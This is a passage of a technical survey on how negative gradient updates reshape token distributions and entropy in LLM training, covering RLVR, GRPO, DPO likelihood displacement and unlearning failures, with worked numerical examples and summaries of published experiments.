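Chen, Shi and colleagues derive the same condition in *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a program checks the model's answers and training makes correct answers more likely and incorrect ones less likely. They sort the updates into four regions, though one of the paper's headings contradicts the derivation.

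| Region | Update | Printed heading | Effect according to the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | Push a likely token up | Entropy decreases | Falls |
| E2 | Push an unlikely token up | Entropy increases | Rises |
| E3 | Push a likely token down | Entropy increases | Rises |
| E4 | Push an unlikely token down | Entropy increases | Falls |

The heading for E4 is a slip, since the sentence under it describes the distribution as getting sharper, and the entropy that Chen and colleagues measured went down. In their explanation of E2, they also write "discouraging" where the update encourages the token.

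They offer a rule of thumb that compares the target's loss with H. If the loss is above H, a small push down on the token always lowers entropy, because the sum in the condition is never negative. The rule is only approximate when the loss is below H. In the example with 0.46, 0.40 and 0.14, the 0.40 token has a loss of 0.92 and H is 1.00, yet pushing it down still lowers entropy. Fixed probability cut-offs are riskier. In their experiments, Chen and colleagues treated tokens with a probability of 0.3 or less as unlikely, but in a broad distribution a token at 0.3 can be the most likely one, and pushing it down then raises entropy.

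### Does the condition hold in full-sized models?

The formula leaves out the effects of shared parameters and how an update changes the text the model writes next. YSS, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics*, tested whether it is useful despite these omissions. They trained the open models Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B on mathematics and question answering, and summed the formula's predictions over every token. Until training collapsed, the running total followed the measured entropy, with rank correlations between 0.76 and 0.95 in four settings.

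The filtering experiments are better evidence than the correlation, because any two quantities that both drift upwards will correlate. Leaving out the updates with the largest predicted rise in entropy kept training stable in all four settings. Also leaving out those with a large predicted fall made training collapse sooner than with no filtering at all. On one mathematics dataset, Gemma collapsed after about 500 steps without filtering and after about 250 with both filters. These runs mixed positive and negative updates, so they test the formula in general rather than gradient ascent alone.

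Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tested negative updates more directly. They gave selected tokens in wrong answers five times the usual weight. Entropy rose when they chose the most likely fifth of the tokens and fell when they chose the least likely fifth. Chen and colleagues allowed larger downward updates on unlikely tokens and smaller ones on likely tokens, and entropy fell steadily. In both studies, entropy moved in the direction the derivation predicts.

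### A fixed target is first flattened, then squeezed

Gradient ascent on a forget set repeatedly lowers the probability of the same tokens. Suppose the target is A, the most likely of the four tokens, and each step has s = 1.

| Steps | A (target) | B | C | D | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.700 | 0.200 | 0.090 | 0.010 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 0.595 | 0.280 | 0.113 | 0.012 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 0.438 | 0.409 | 0.140 | 0.013 | 1.06 |
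| 3 | 0.240 | 0.593 | 0.154 | 0.013 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.082 | 0.778 | 0.131 | 0.009 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.017 | 0.899 | 0.079 | 0.005 | 0.39 |

The distribution widens for two steps, because A's probability falls and all the other tokens gain. B then overtakes A, and the same update starts concentrating probability on B. By the fifth step, B has 90% of the probability and entropy is less than half its starting value.

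For small steps, the two proved rules limit where entropy can turn from rising to falling. It cannot fall while A is still the most likely token, and it cannot rise once A's probability has dropped below Σp². A large step can skip past the turning point. After the second step, the condition still predicts a slight rise, but the third step is large enough to move the distribution past the entropy peak to where entropy falls.

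Whether ascent has raised or lowered entropy therefore depends on how many steps have been taken. Entropy returns to its original value of 0.83 between the third and fourth steps, although by then the model favours a different token. Comparing entropy only before and after a run could miss both the flattening and the start of the squeeze.

### Why drawing new outputs changes the result

Ascent on a fixed forget set is off-policy because the unwanted texts stay the same however the model changes. On-policy training samples new outputs from the current model each round and lowers the probability of the wrong ones. An output that has become unlikely is rarely sampled again, so training seldom lowers its probability further.

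In the example, suppose the program updates the model only when it draws A. The first update takes 1.4 draws on average, the fifth takes about 12, and a sixth would take 58. By then, most draws are B. If B is a right answer, no update pushes it down, and the model can stay concentrated on it. If B is also wrong, the next update will probably lower B, which is now the peak, and one such step raises entropy from 0.39 to 0.43. On-policy negative updates tend to lower whichever output is currently most likely, whereas updates on a fixed target don't push down the new peaks that form.

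*A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR* (Wang, Steeves and Liu, 2026) shows that a small step has zero expected effect on entropy if training pushes down every sampled token equally, right or wrong, and the samples come from the model's own distribution. In the four-token example, the program draws A 70% of the time, and the widening from those draws exactly offsets the narrowing from the others. Even for a step with s = 1, the average entropy only falls from 0.834 to 0.826.

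The balance fails when the program samples from a distribution other than the model's own. Text-generation software often favours likely tokens by discarding unlikely ones or using a temperature below one. Training then pushes likely tokens down too often, and Wang, Steeves and Liu prove that an equal downward push raises entropy in this case. If the sampler favours unlikely tokens, the same push lowers entropy.

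| How the program draws the token | Expected change in entropy per unit of s |
|---|---|
| In proportion to the model's probabilities | 0 |
| From A and B only, keeping their relative odds | +0.036 |
| All four tokens equally often | −0.190 |

The same law applies to a fixed target if we treat it as a sampler that always returns one token. When that token is the most likely one, the sampler favours likely tokens as strongly as possible, and ascent widens the distribution. Once the token has become the least likely, the sampler favours unlikely tokens as strongly as possible, and ascent narrows the distribution.

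Wang, Steeves and Liu trained a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics and varied how they treated responses that ran past the length limit. Counting these responses as failures strengthened the overall downward push. When the sampler cut off unlikely tokens, this raised entropy, while excluding the responses from the loss lowered it. With sampling from the model's full distribution, the runs were indistinguishable. The widening can reinforce itself, because a flatter distribution has more probability in the tail that the sampler discards, which makes the mismatch larger. In longer runs where they raised entropy at the start, it kept climbing only with the truncated sampler.

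These claims are about averages. *Beyond the Sampled Token* implies that a single on-policy negative update on an unlikely token still narrows the distribution. On-policy training changes how often such updates happen and which tokens they affect.

### Learning from wrong answers only

If on-policy negative updates preserve the spread of outputs, a model might improve by training on its mistakes alone. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B. The models generated eight answers to each of 7,500 mathematics problems. One training method only lowered the probability of wrong answers, another only raised the probability of right ones, and two standard algorithms, PPO and GRPO, did both.

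The main measure was Pass@k, the percentage of problems for which at least one of k attempts is right. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. When k is large, variety also raises the score, because a model that keeps repeating one wrong answer gains nothing from further attempts. The results below are for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH test set and on AIME 2025, a harder competition.

| Training | MATH, k = 1 | MATH, k = 256 | AIME, k = 1 | AIME, k = 256 |
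|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Right answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Both (GRPO) | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |

Training on wrong answers alone gave most of the gain in accuracy without reducing what the model could solve given many attempts. The AIME result at k = 256 is weaker evidence than it looks, since the gain over the untrained model is only two of the competition's 30 problems. Entropy on unseen problems stayed close to the original model's, while training on right answers alone made it drop quickly. All the versions included a very small bonus for high entropy, so the bonus can't explain the difference between them, though it may have helped a little.

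Zhu and colleagues attribute the result partly to a push on each sampled token proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the token's probability, so the push would fade as the token becomes unlikely. That formula describes a simplified objective, but the one they trained with divides p by its value when the token was sampled. For the first update after sampling, this ratio is one and the push is 1 − p, as in plain gradient ascent. The damage is still limited because the model rarely samples unlikely tokens and because clipping stops the push on a token once its probability has fallen 20% below its value at sampling. The push also stops on problems the model no longer gets wrong, as Zhu and colleagues note, whereas plain ascent on a forget set has no such stopping point.

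Performance eventually declined noticeably when training on wrong answers alone continued for hundreds of steps. Keeping the updates on right answers at a tenth of their usual weight avoided the decline.

Tang and colleagues repeated the comparison on three models and found that the benefit depends on the model. Training on wrong answers alone matched a standard algorithm's Pass@32 only on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one of the two models that Zhu and colleagues had used. On a model already trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, it damaged reasoning ability. On Qwen3-8B-Base, scores fluctuated without steady progress and the model eventually wrote garbled characters. Tang and colleagues explain that repeated updates moved probability away from likely tokens until irrelevant ones became common, so the distribution spread too widely, which is the opposite of squeezing.

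*A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization* reports both failures in SmolLM3-3B, another open model, when it was trained on one type of token at a time. Negative updates on tokens with probability above Σp² raised entropy, and the text became increasingly random. Negative updates on tokens with probability below Σp² improved scores at first, but the model later became confident and repetitive. A mixture of the two can keep entropy steady for a while, which may be why training on wrong answers works as long as it does.

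*EAPO* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to medical questions with no single right answer. It used Qwen3-8B and treated every response that scored below its group's average as negative. Training on the negative responses alone again kept entropy higher than training on the better ones. On one test set, it also produced answers that overlapped more with the reference answers, but another language model rated their quality at 0.544, against 0.783 after training on the better responses. Giving negative responses five times the weight of positive ones produced the highest reward during training, though the reward fluctuated widely towards the end.

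### Entropy surges in agent training

Shared parameters can make a negative update widen the distribution even when its target is not the most likely output. In *Cyclical Entropy Eruption*, Li, Im and Li (2026) trained language models as agents to carry out household tasks in a text-based world or shop on a simulated website. Entropy first fell while the models learned the required format for actions. It then surged, subsided and surged again, often several times in a run.

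Li, Im and Li attribute the surges to the similarity between successful and failed attempts. Both consist largely of the same formatted actions, so the model represents them similarly. Lowering the probability of a failed attempt therefore also lowers the probability of successful ones. By this stage, correctly formatted attempts are among the model's likeliest outputs, and when likely outputs lose probability to unlikely ones, entropy rises. The flatter distribution then produces more varied attempts that interfere with each other less. Training can concentrate on the successful ones again, which restores the conditions for another surge.

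During the surges, the models repeated more sentences within a response and more often chose product features that were not on the web page. Entropy across attempts can therefore be high even when each attempt is repetitive. Adding a loss that separated the representations of successful and failed attempts made training more stable. With one Llama model, it raised the success rate from 0% to 79.69%, which supports the proposed cause.

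Li, Im and Li regard the repeating cycle as specific to agents. Single surges also occur outside agent training. YSS and colleagues saw entropy rise sharply during ordinary mathematics training, at the same time as performance collapsed.

### ReLearn's measurements after unlearning

Most of this evidence comes from reinforcement learning, but *ReLearn* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) examined token probabilities after unlearning. It used questions about invented private details to compare gradient ascent and NPO with its own method, which trains a model on replacement answers. Both baselines also had a retain loss and updated only the parameters that mattered most for forgetting. The comparison looked at the five most likely tokens for each model.

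The results depended on the shape of the original distribution. Llama-2-7B-chat started with several likely tokens. NPO made the second most likely token the most likely one, while gradient ascent scattered the probability over apparently random tokens. Gemma-2-2B started with one dominant token, and unlearning left a more uniform distribution over random tokens.

The NPO result looks like the third row of steps in the fixed-target example, where B has just overtaken A. NPO's push fades during training, so the model may have stopped near this stage.

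The Gemma result is also compatible with the softmax equations. Suppose the target has a probability of 0.97 and three other tokens have 0.01 each. Ascent raises the three equally, and entropy climbs from 0.17 towards 1.10, the value for three equally likely tokens. Squeezing requires one of the remaining tokens to be more likely than the others. If one starts slightly ahead, the gap grows with every step but may still be small when the run ends.

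Gradient ascent on Llama is harder to explain. With a fixed target in a single context, the runner-up should have kept gaining probability, but the probability spread out instead. Xu and colleagues suggest that ascent then suppresses each new top token in turn. The update in that context does not do this by itself, so something else would have to cause the suppression. The runner-up might be a target in other forgotten answers, or its last-layer vector might be similar to the target's, so that both tokens fall when the features change. The retain loss could also have moved probability around.

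The unlearned Llama model answered questions with strings such as "at at", and its answers to the forgotten questions had a perplexity of 1.86, compared with 8.60 for the original model. Such predictable text seems to conflict with scattered probabilities, but both could occur if the model spreads probability over many possible first tokens and then repeats whichever one it generates.

Five probabilities from the end of a run can't show whether squeezing is at work, because they omit the rest of the vocabulary and how the distribution changed during the run. A better test would record the full distribution in the same contexts throughout the run. If squeezing is at work, the runner-up's probability should rise first and fall only when updates from other examples or changes in the features push it down. Repeating the run with only one answer to forget and only the last layer trainable would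 remove most of those influences, so probability should then concentrate on the runner-up instead of spreading out.

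## Evidence from whole sequences and preference training

The proof of the squeezing effect covers only one token in one context. An answer has many tokens, each with its own context, so a single update changes many distributions. Ren and Sutherland extended their analysis to whole texts and tested it on preference training, which raises the probability of some answers and lowers the probability of others.

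### How an update on one text changes another

For a small training step on a text u, they write the change in the model's log-probabilities on another text o as a product of three parts:

Δ log π(o) ≈ −η · A(o) · K(o, u) · G(u).

G is how fast the loss on u rises with each logit, and gradient ascent reverses its sign. K is the similarity between the two texts, and it is large when a step that moves the logits on u also moves the logits on o. A is the effect of the softmax, which turns changes in logits into changes in log-probability by subtracting the average change, weighted by the current probabilities. When u has many tokens, their effects add up.

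In the earlier example with probabilities 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01, pushing down D with s = 1 changes the logits by +0.70, +0.20, +0.09 and −0.99. The probability-weighted average of these changes is 0.53. Subtracting this average from each change shows that A gains about 0.17 in log-probability and B loses about 0.33. The exact figures are 0.14 and 0.36, which differ because the formula is accurate only for small steps. For a second text with the same probabilities but half the similarity, the formula gives changes half as large.

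The formula describes one step, but training takes thousands, and K changes as the parameters change. Ren and Sutherland therefore assume that relative similarities stay fairly stable, so if training on one text affects a second text more than a third, it continues to do so. They checked this by computing K for 200 images of handwritten digits while training a small classifier. K was unsettled for about the first 30 passes through the data. After that, its size still changed a lot, but the ranking of which digits affected each other most was generally stable.

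Calculating K for a language model would take far too much computation, so the paper estimated a lower bound on its size from the observed changes in probability. The bound stayed fairly stable during training. This is weaker evidence that K is stable than the digit experiment, because K can change while its lower bound does not. The decomposition is more useful for explaining which texts an update affects than for predicting the size of the effect after a long training run.

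### Why preference training is only a partial test

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Let d₊ and d₋ be the changes in the two answers' log-probabilities relative to a frozen reference model, usually the model as it was before DPO. The loss is

−log σ(β(d₊ − d₋)), where σ(m) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ)

and β is a constant that the developer chooses. Each step pushes the preferred answer up and the rejected answer down with the same weight, β(1 − σ(m)), where m = β(d₊ − d₋). With β = 0.1, this weight starts at 0.05 and falls to 0.012 once the gap has widened by 20.

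Unlike plain gradient ascent, DPO therefore pairs every negative update with a positive one, and both shrink as the model learns to separate the answers. However, the loss depends only on the gap between the answers' log-probabilities, so it can fall while both answers become less likely. If the preferred answer's log-probability falls by 10 and the rejected answer's by 30, the loss goes down, although the preferred answer is now about 22,000 times less likely.

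The answers in a DPO dataset often come from people or other models, so the rejected answer may be improbable under the model being trained from the start. In this respect DPO resembles the later part of a gradient ascent run, when the memorised text is already improbable.

### Where the probability went

Ren and Sutherland used 5,000 random training examples from each of two public datasets, Anthropic-HH and UltraFeedback. They trained Pythia models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and Qwen1.5 models with 0.5 and 1.8 billion. For 500 of the training prompts, they tracked the log-probabilities of 14 kinds of response. These included the preferred and rejected answers, rephrased versions of both, answers to other questions, random English sentences and the preferred answer's words in shuffled order.

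In the main DPO experiment, every tracked response lost probability, including the preferred one. The rejected answer fell faster than its rephrasings, while the preferred answer fell more slowly than its own. Rephrasings of the preferred answer also fell more slowly than those of the rejected answer, although the model had trained on neither. The similarity term K explains this ordering, because training on an answer also changes the probability of similar texts. K does not explain why shuffled words, which resemble neither answer, fell much faster than they had during ordinary fine-tuning at the same learning rate. In runs across several models, the preferred answer's probability rose before it fell.

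Fourteen falling curves can't show where the probability went, because there are far too many possible texts to track. Ren and Sutherland therefore recorded the log-probability of the model's most likely token at every position in each preferred answer. The sum of these values rose from −113 to −63 in eight passes through the data. The log-probability of the preferred answer itself had risen less during ordinary fine-tuning, from −130 to −90. If the answers were 100 tokens long, the typical probability of the top token would have risen from 0.32 to 0.53.

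This is the best evidence that squeezing occurs in full language models, because the top token at each position competes with the entire vocabulary. Where the preferred answer's token is the top token, it adds the same amount to the rising sum and to the preferred answer's falling sum. The gap between them must therefore widen at positions where the preferred answer uses a less likely token, and squeezing should make those tokens even less likely. The top tokens do not form an answer that the model would write, because the model predicts each one from the preferred answer's text rather than from the top tokens before it.

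Ren's thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, adds a similar measurement for the top tokens after random, unrelated text. Their log-probability also rose steadily during DPO, so the narrowing was not confined to the answers used in training. The thesis links this narrowing to the repetitive writing that some models produce after DPO, and includes a reply that keeps repeating "thank you for using me".

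Ren and Sutherland also compared zero, one and ten passes of ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred answers before DPO. With more fine-tuning, the likelihood of the tracked responses fell faster during DPO. They attribute this to a more peaked starting distribution and less likely rejected answers, both of which strengthen squeezing. This comparison alone is weak evidence, because ten passes over the same examples change a model in many other ways. In a more specific test, they fine-tuned on both the preferred and rejected answers, so that the rejected answers no longer started out unlikely. This slowed both the fall in the likelihood of the other responses and the rise in that of the top tokens, which supports their explanation.

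### Why positive and negative updates do not cancel

The positive and negative updates cancel completely until the two answers diverge. After that, how much they cancel depends on how similar the answers' contexts are. Suppose the model gives tokens A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01 in both contexts. Training pushes D down in the rejected answer's context and C up in the preferred answer's context, with s = 1 and only the last layer changing. The table gives the resulting probabilities in the rejected answer's context.

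| Similarity of the contexts | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 0.610 | 0.174 | 0.213 | 0.003 |
| Half | 0.723 | 0.161 | 0.113 | 0.003 |
| None | 0.803 | 0.139 | 0.056 | 0.002 |

At half similarity, the most likely token already gains instead of losing. Every position after the answers diverge can add to the effect.

*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* summarises the cumulative effect of updates as "Positive gradients scatter, negative gradients unite." Many words can correctly complete a sentence such as "My favourite video game is", so positive updates from different examples raise different tokens. Negative updates on different tokens all raise whichever token is already the most likely. In the four-token example, one step that combines a single upward push on each of B, C and D lowers A from 0.70 to 0.14 and raises entropy from 0.83 to 1.13. Pushing the same three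 tokens down instead raises A to 0.97 and cuts entropy to 0.16.

The contrast depends on which tokens the updates target. If some negative updates fell on A, they would counteract the concentration. In the thesis's 16-token test, the most likely token sometimes changed during training, so probability did not always build up on the token that was most likely at the start. Random drift might also explain the more peaked predictions in that test.

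Accumulation across examples could also explain why a preferred answer's probability falls only later in training. In a dataset of 5,000 pairs, each preferred answer gets one direct upward update per pass and small side effects from the other 4,999 pairs. If the direct update raised its log-probability by 2 and each of the other pairs lowered it by 0.001, its log-probability would fall by about 3 per pass. Squeezing strengthens as the rejected answers become less likely, so the side effects can grow during training.

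### When preferred and rejected answers are similar

Razin and colleagues give a different explanation for likelihood displacement, their term for a fall in the average log-probability of the preferred answers even though the training loss improves. They consider it benign if the probability moves to equally good answers, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

They found that the preferred token's probability fell even when training on a single prompt with one-token answers, so the fall does not have to build up over long sequences or thousands of examples. Each prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The table shows the largest fall during training, averaged over ten runs.

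| Model | Preferred token | Rejected token | Preferred token's probability | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other forms of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

Training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" could make it say "Yes". Squeezing with fixed features cannot cause this fall in the preferred token's probability, so Razin and colleagues trace it to changes in the features. The loss moves the feature vector towards the preferred token's last-layer vector and away from the rejected token's. Suppose these last-layer vectors are (2, 1) and (4, 1). The feature vector then moves in the direction (−2, 0), and a step of (−0.2, 0) lowers the preferred token's logit by 0.4 and the rejected token's by 0.8. The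 gap between the two logits widens as intended, but a third token with the last-layer vector (0, 3) keeps its logit and so gains probability from both.

For longer answers, they derived a similarity score from the model's features. Let S₊ be the sum of the feature vectors at every position in the preferred answer, and S₋ the same sum for the rejected answer. The centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, is

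CHES = S₊ · S₋ − ‖S₊‖².

Researchers divided preference data into groups of 512 pairs by score and ran DPO on each group separately. On UltraFeedback, the probability of the preferred answers fell more in groups with higher scores, without exception, and rose in the groups with low scores. The number of edits needed to turn one answer in a pair into the other did not predict the fall.

Displacement can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train two models to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of answers the models had written. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals. The refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. Training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the drop.

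Sampling answers from the model does not prevent this kind of damage. Such answers are usually likely at the start, but the pairs stayed fixed during training, so the rejected answers could become unlikely later in the run.

Displacement also occurs outside the training examples. *DPO-Shift* (2025) compared models before and after DPO on a test set and found that both preferred and rejected answers had become much less likely. The squeezing explanation, in which tokens gain probability because they were already likely, is compatible with the similarity explanation, in which feature changes can make a preferred answer less likely along with a rejected one. A drop in the preferred answer's probability is therefore not enough to diagnose squeezing, and a rise in the top token's probability is stronger evidence.

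### The curvature account

Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, attribute the squeezing effect to curvature, which measures how quickly the gradient changes as the logits change. They track the residual, the difference between the model's probabilities and a target distribution that gives all its probability to one token. A small ascent step of size s multiplies the residual's component in a given direction by about 1 + sλ, where λ is the curvature in that direction. The residual therefore grows fastest in the directions of highest curvature.

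In the four-token example, the three curvatures are about 0.33, 0.12 and 0.01. Moving along the direction of highest curvature raises A, lowers mainly B and C, and barely changes D. With s = 0.1, the part of the residual along this direction grows by about 3% in one step, while the other two parts grow by about 1% and 0.1%. The softmax calculation gives the same movement of probability. In a model with fixed features, the setting Luo and colleagues analyse, curvature is therefore another way to describe squeezing rather than a separate cause.

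Luo and colleagues therefore tested sharpness-aware minimisation as a remedy. This method computes each gradient at slightly shifted parameters, which can dampen growth in high-curvature directions. They used it in DPO, training GPT-2 on comparisons of answers to questions and Pythia-2.8B on summaries of Reddit posts. It raised the probability of preferred responses, slowed the fall for rejected ones and stopped the model's most confident responses from gaining probability. These results are consistent with the curvature explanation, but they do not show that curvature is the cause, because the method changes the whole update.

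Luo and colleagues treat squeezing and likelihood displacement as the same effect, but their analysis holds features fixed, so it doesn't cover the feature changes that Razin and colleagues found. When Luo's group repeated the refusal experiment with Gemma-2B-IT, training for one epoch, DPO lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts only from 80.5% to 77.0%, so the damage probably depends heavily on the training settings.

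Direct measurements of squeezing during DPO, based on the most confident tokens, appear to exist only for models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, from a family released in 2023. Luo and colleagues also trained the larger Mistral-7B, but they measured its loss and answer quality instead.

### Separating the positive and negative parts

Tracking probabilities during DPO shows only the combined effect of its positive and negative updates. Yue Wang, Qizhou Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, separated the two effects with a method called endpoint probing. They collected the fully trained model's answers to prompts it had not trained on. At earlier checkpoints, they took the dot product of the gradient of the loss on those answers and the gradient of either the positive or the negative part of the objective. A positive dot product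 means a small step on that part moves the model towards its final answers.

They applied this to DPO with Pythia-2.8B and the newer Qwen3-1.7B. They also tested two reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO, and NPO on TOFU with Llama 3.2 models.

| Training | Effect of positive updates | Effect of negative updates |
|---|---|---|
| NPO | None used | Towards the final answers |
| DPO, prompts from the training dataset's distribution | Towards | No clear effect |
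| DPO, prompts from another dataset, early | Towards | Away |
| DPO, prompts from another dataset, late | Away | Towards |
| PPO and GRPO | Towards | Away |

The NPO result is unsurprising because only negative updates shaped the final answers. The DPO results are more informative. If negative updates had steadily concentrated probability on the model's final answers, their scores should have been positive throughout. Yue Wang and colleagues conclude that extending the one-step squeezing result to a whole DPO run can be misleading.

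Their results are compatible with the rise in the top tokens' probability that Ren and Sutherland measured. Endpoint probing tests whether a model moves towards particular final answers, not whether its distribution narrows. A negative update can concentrate probability on the answer that is currently most likely, and later updates can make a different answer the most likely. An update that moves the model away from its final answers can also be useful. When Yue Wang and colleagues removed the negative part early in training, or the positive part late in training, the resulting models won fewer comparisons of answer quality.

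### Negative updates in GRPO

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several answers to each question. It computes a weight for each answer by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If six of eight answers are right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, each right answer gets a weight of +0.58 and each wrong answer −1.73. Training raises or lowers each answer's probability according to its weight.

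GRPO and related algorithms train on answers sampled from a recent version of the model, which are usually more likely under the model than the rejected answers in a fixed dataset. Squeezing should therefore be weaker, but negative updates can still keep the probability of correct answers from rising. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, found that these algorithms frequently raise a correct answer's log-probability by less than a small threshold, or lower it. They call this lazy likelihood displacement.

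This happens partly because GRPO gives every token in a wrong answer the same negative weight. A wrong solution to a mathematics problem may contain many correct steps, and lowering their probability can also lower the probability of right solutions that use similar steps. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* reports that reducing the penalty on the tokens that most lowered the probability of right answers made the problem much smaller. This suggests that the cause is interference between similar answers, which Razin and colleagues also identified as the cause in DPO.

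*On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) presents a theorem about models that use tools such as search engines. An update raises a correct answer's probability less, or even lowers it, when the wrong answers have internal representations similar to the correct answer's or when the model assigns the wrong answers low probability. Sampling from the current model does not remove the risk from low probability, because a long answer can contain tokens that were improbable when they were sampled.

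## When the wording is forgotten and the content remains

Squeezing moves probability to outputs the model already favours, whatever those outputs mean. In unlearning, their meaning decides whether the method has worked, because a model that loses one sentence about a private fact may simply favour another sentence stating the same fact. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, argue that this often happens with gradient ascent and its variants. They call it spurious unlearning: the model no longer gives the target wording but still gives its content. Their argument runs as follows:

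1. The probabilities of all possible answers to a question sum to one, so whatever ascent takes from the target answer must go to other answers.
2. Most of it goes to answers that were already likely.
3. For a question about the forget set, the likely answers are often paraphrases of the target.
4. The content therefore survives in different words.

Li and colleagues offer this as a conjecture and then test it. They use "squeezing effect" more loosely than Ren and Sutherland do, for any movement of probability into a group of likely answers. Ren and Sutherland's result is about the single most likely token, so it does not establish the second step for whole answers.

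The conclusion can hold even without squeezing. Suppose a model is asked what language an author writes in, and gradient ascent removes the memorised sentence without changing the relative odds of the other answers.

| Answer | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised sentence, naming English | 0.74 | 0.00 |
| Shorter sentence, naming English | 0.16 | 0.62 |
| Another paraphrase, naming English | 0.06 | 0.23 |
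| Sentences naming other languages | 0.04 | 0.15 |

The model no longer produces the memorised sentence, but the probability that it names English has fallen only from 0.96 to 0.85. Squeezing would move still more probability to the shorter sentence.

A real update complicates this argument because it works on tokens. Ascent makes the memorised sentence's opening word less likely, so a different opening such as "She" can become more likely. It also makes "English" less likely where the memorised sentence names the language, and the tokens that become more likely there are probably other languages. Whether "English" also becomes less likely after "She mainly writes in" depends on how similar the model's features are in the two contexts. If they are very similar, ascent on the memorised sentence suppresses the fact in both, so the paraphrase survives only if the update mostly affects the original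 wording.

### The likelihood-band experiment

Li and colleagues tested the conjecture on TOFU's 10% task. They collected answers from the original model with beam search, which builds answers token by token while keeping several of the most probable partial answers. They sorted them by probability into a likely band (the top 20%), a middle band (the next 40%) and an unlikely band (the last 40%). A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then rated how close each answer was in meaning to the original one, and did the same for answers from a retrained model and from a model unlearned with NPO.

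Answers in the likely band were closest in meaning to the originals. The NPO model's answers ranked just below them, above the middle band, and were considerably closer to the originals than the retrained model's answers were.

Li and colleagues also tracked the log-probabilities of the bands during training. Both gradient ascent and NPO at first raised the likely band while lowering the target. NPO kept the likely band high, but under gradient ascent the rise did not last because continued updates degraded the whole model. This difference is consistent with how strongly each method updates the model once the target has become improbable. Gradient ascent's updates stay near full strength, while NPO's shrink and leave the paraphrases largely unaffected.

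The comparison with the retrained model is the most useful part of the experiment because it accounts for answers that a model could guess without having seen the data. The ordering of the bands is less surprising. Fine-tuning had taught the original model to give the target answer, and beam search tends to return close variants of a model's top answer, so the likely band would resemble the target almost by construction. Even the answers in the unlikely band came from beam search, so they are still far more probable than most possible text.

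A rise in the likely band also doesn't prove squeezing in the strict sense, because removing a memorised answer can raise the probability of every alternative, including the unlikely ones. Some of the content in NPO's answers may have survived because the updates faded before they affected other wordings.

The judge's instructions add some uncertainty because they describe the task as assessing unlearning but define a score of 5 as both "success" and "identical meaning". An answer with identical meaning is a failure of unlearning. Li and colleagues also treat a higher similarity score as better when they compare their own training methods, BS-T and BS-S, with the baselines, but as worse when they interpret the bands. Inconsistent scoring would be unlikely to produce the orderly ranking they report, but the exact distances between the groups are less reliable.

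### Two answers that score well

Very different failures can get good automatic scores, as two examples from a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model show. Asked what the parents of an invented author, Takashi Nakamura, did for a living, the original model answers that his father was a mechanic and his mother a florist. After gradient ascent, the model repeats "always" until it reaches its length limit. Asked in which language Hsiao Yun-Hwa writes, the model answers after NPO, "She mainly writes in English", which is the same language given in the answer it was meant to forget.

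| Answer | Probability | ROUGE-L | Inverted truth ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answer about the language | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| NPO's answer about the language | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| Gradient ascent's answer about the parents | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Li and colleagues treat lower values as better forgetting on all three scores, so the ruined model looks perfect and the leaking one looks fairly successful.

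The probability score covers only the exact original sentence, not other sentences that name English. TOFU takes the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so a fall from 0.98 to 0.06 is larger than it looks. For a 15-token sentence, the probability of the whole sentence would drop from 0.74 to about 5 × 10⁻¹⁹, so the model would effectively never generate it.

TOFU's ROUGE-L score is the length of the longest sequence of words that both answers contain in the same order, divided by the length of the original answer. NPO's answer shares "writes in English" with an original of 15 words, so it scores 3/15, or 0.20. If the model had wrongly said "She mainly writes in French", it would have scored 0.13. The original sentence with only "English" changed to "French" would also be wrong, but it would score 0.93. The score therefore depends much more on the phrasing than on the one fact the question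 asks for.

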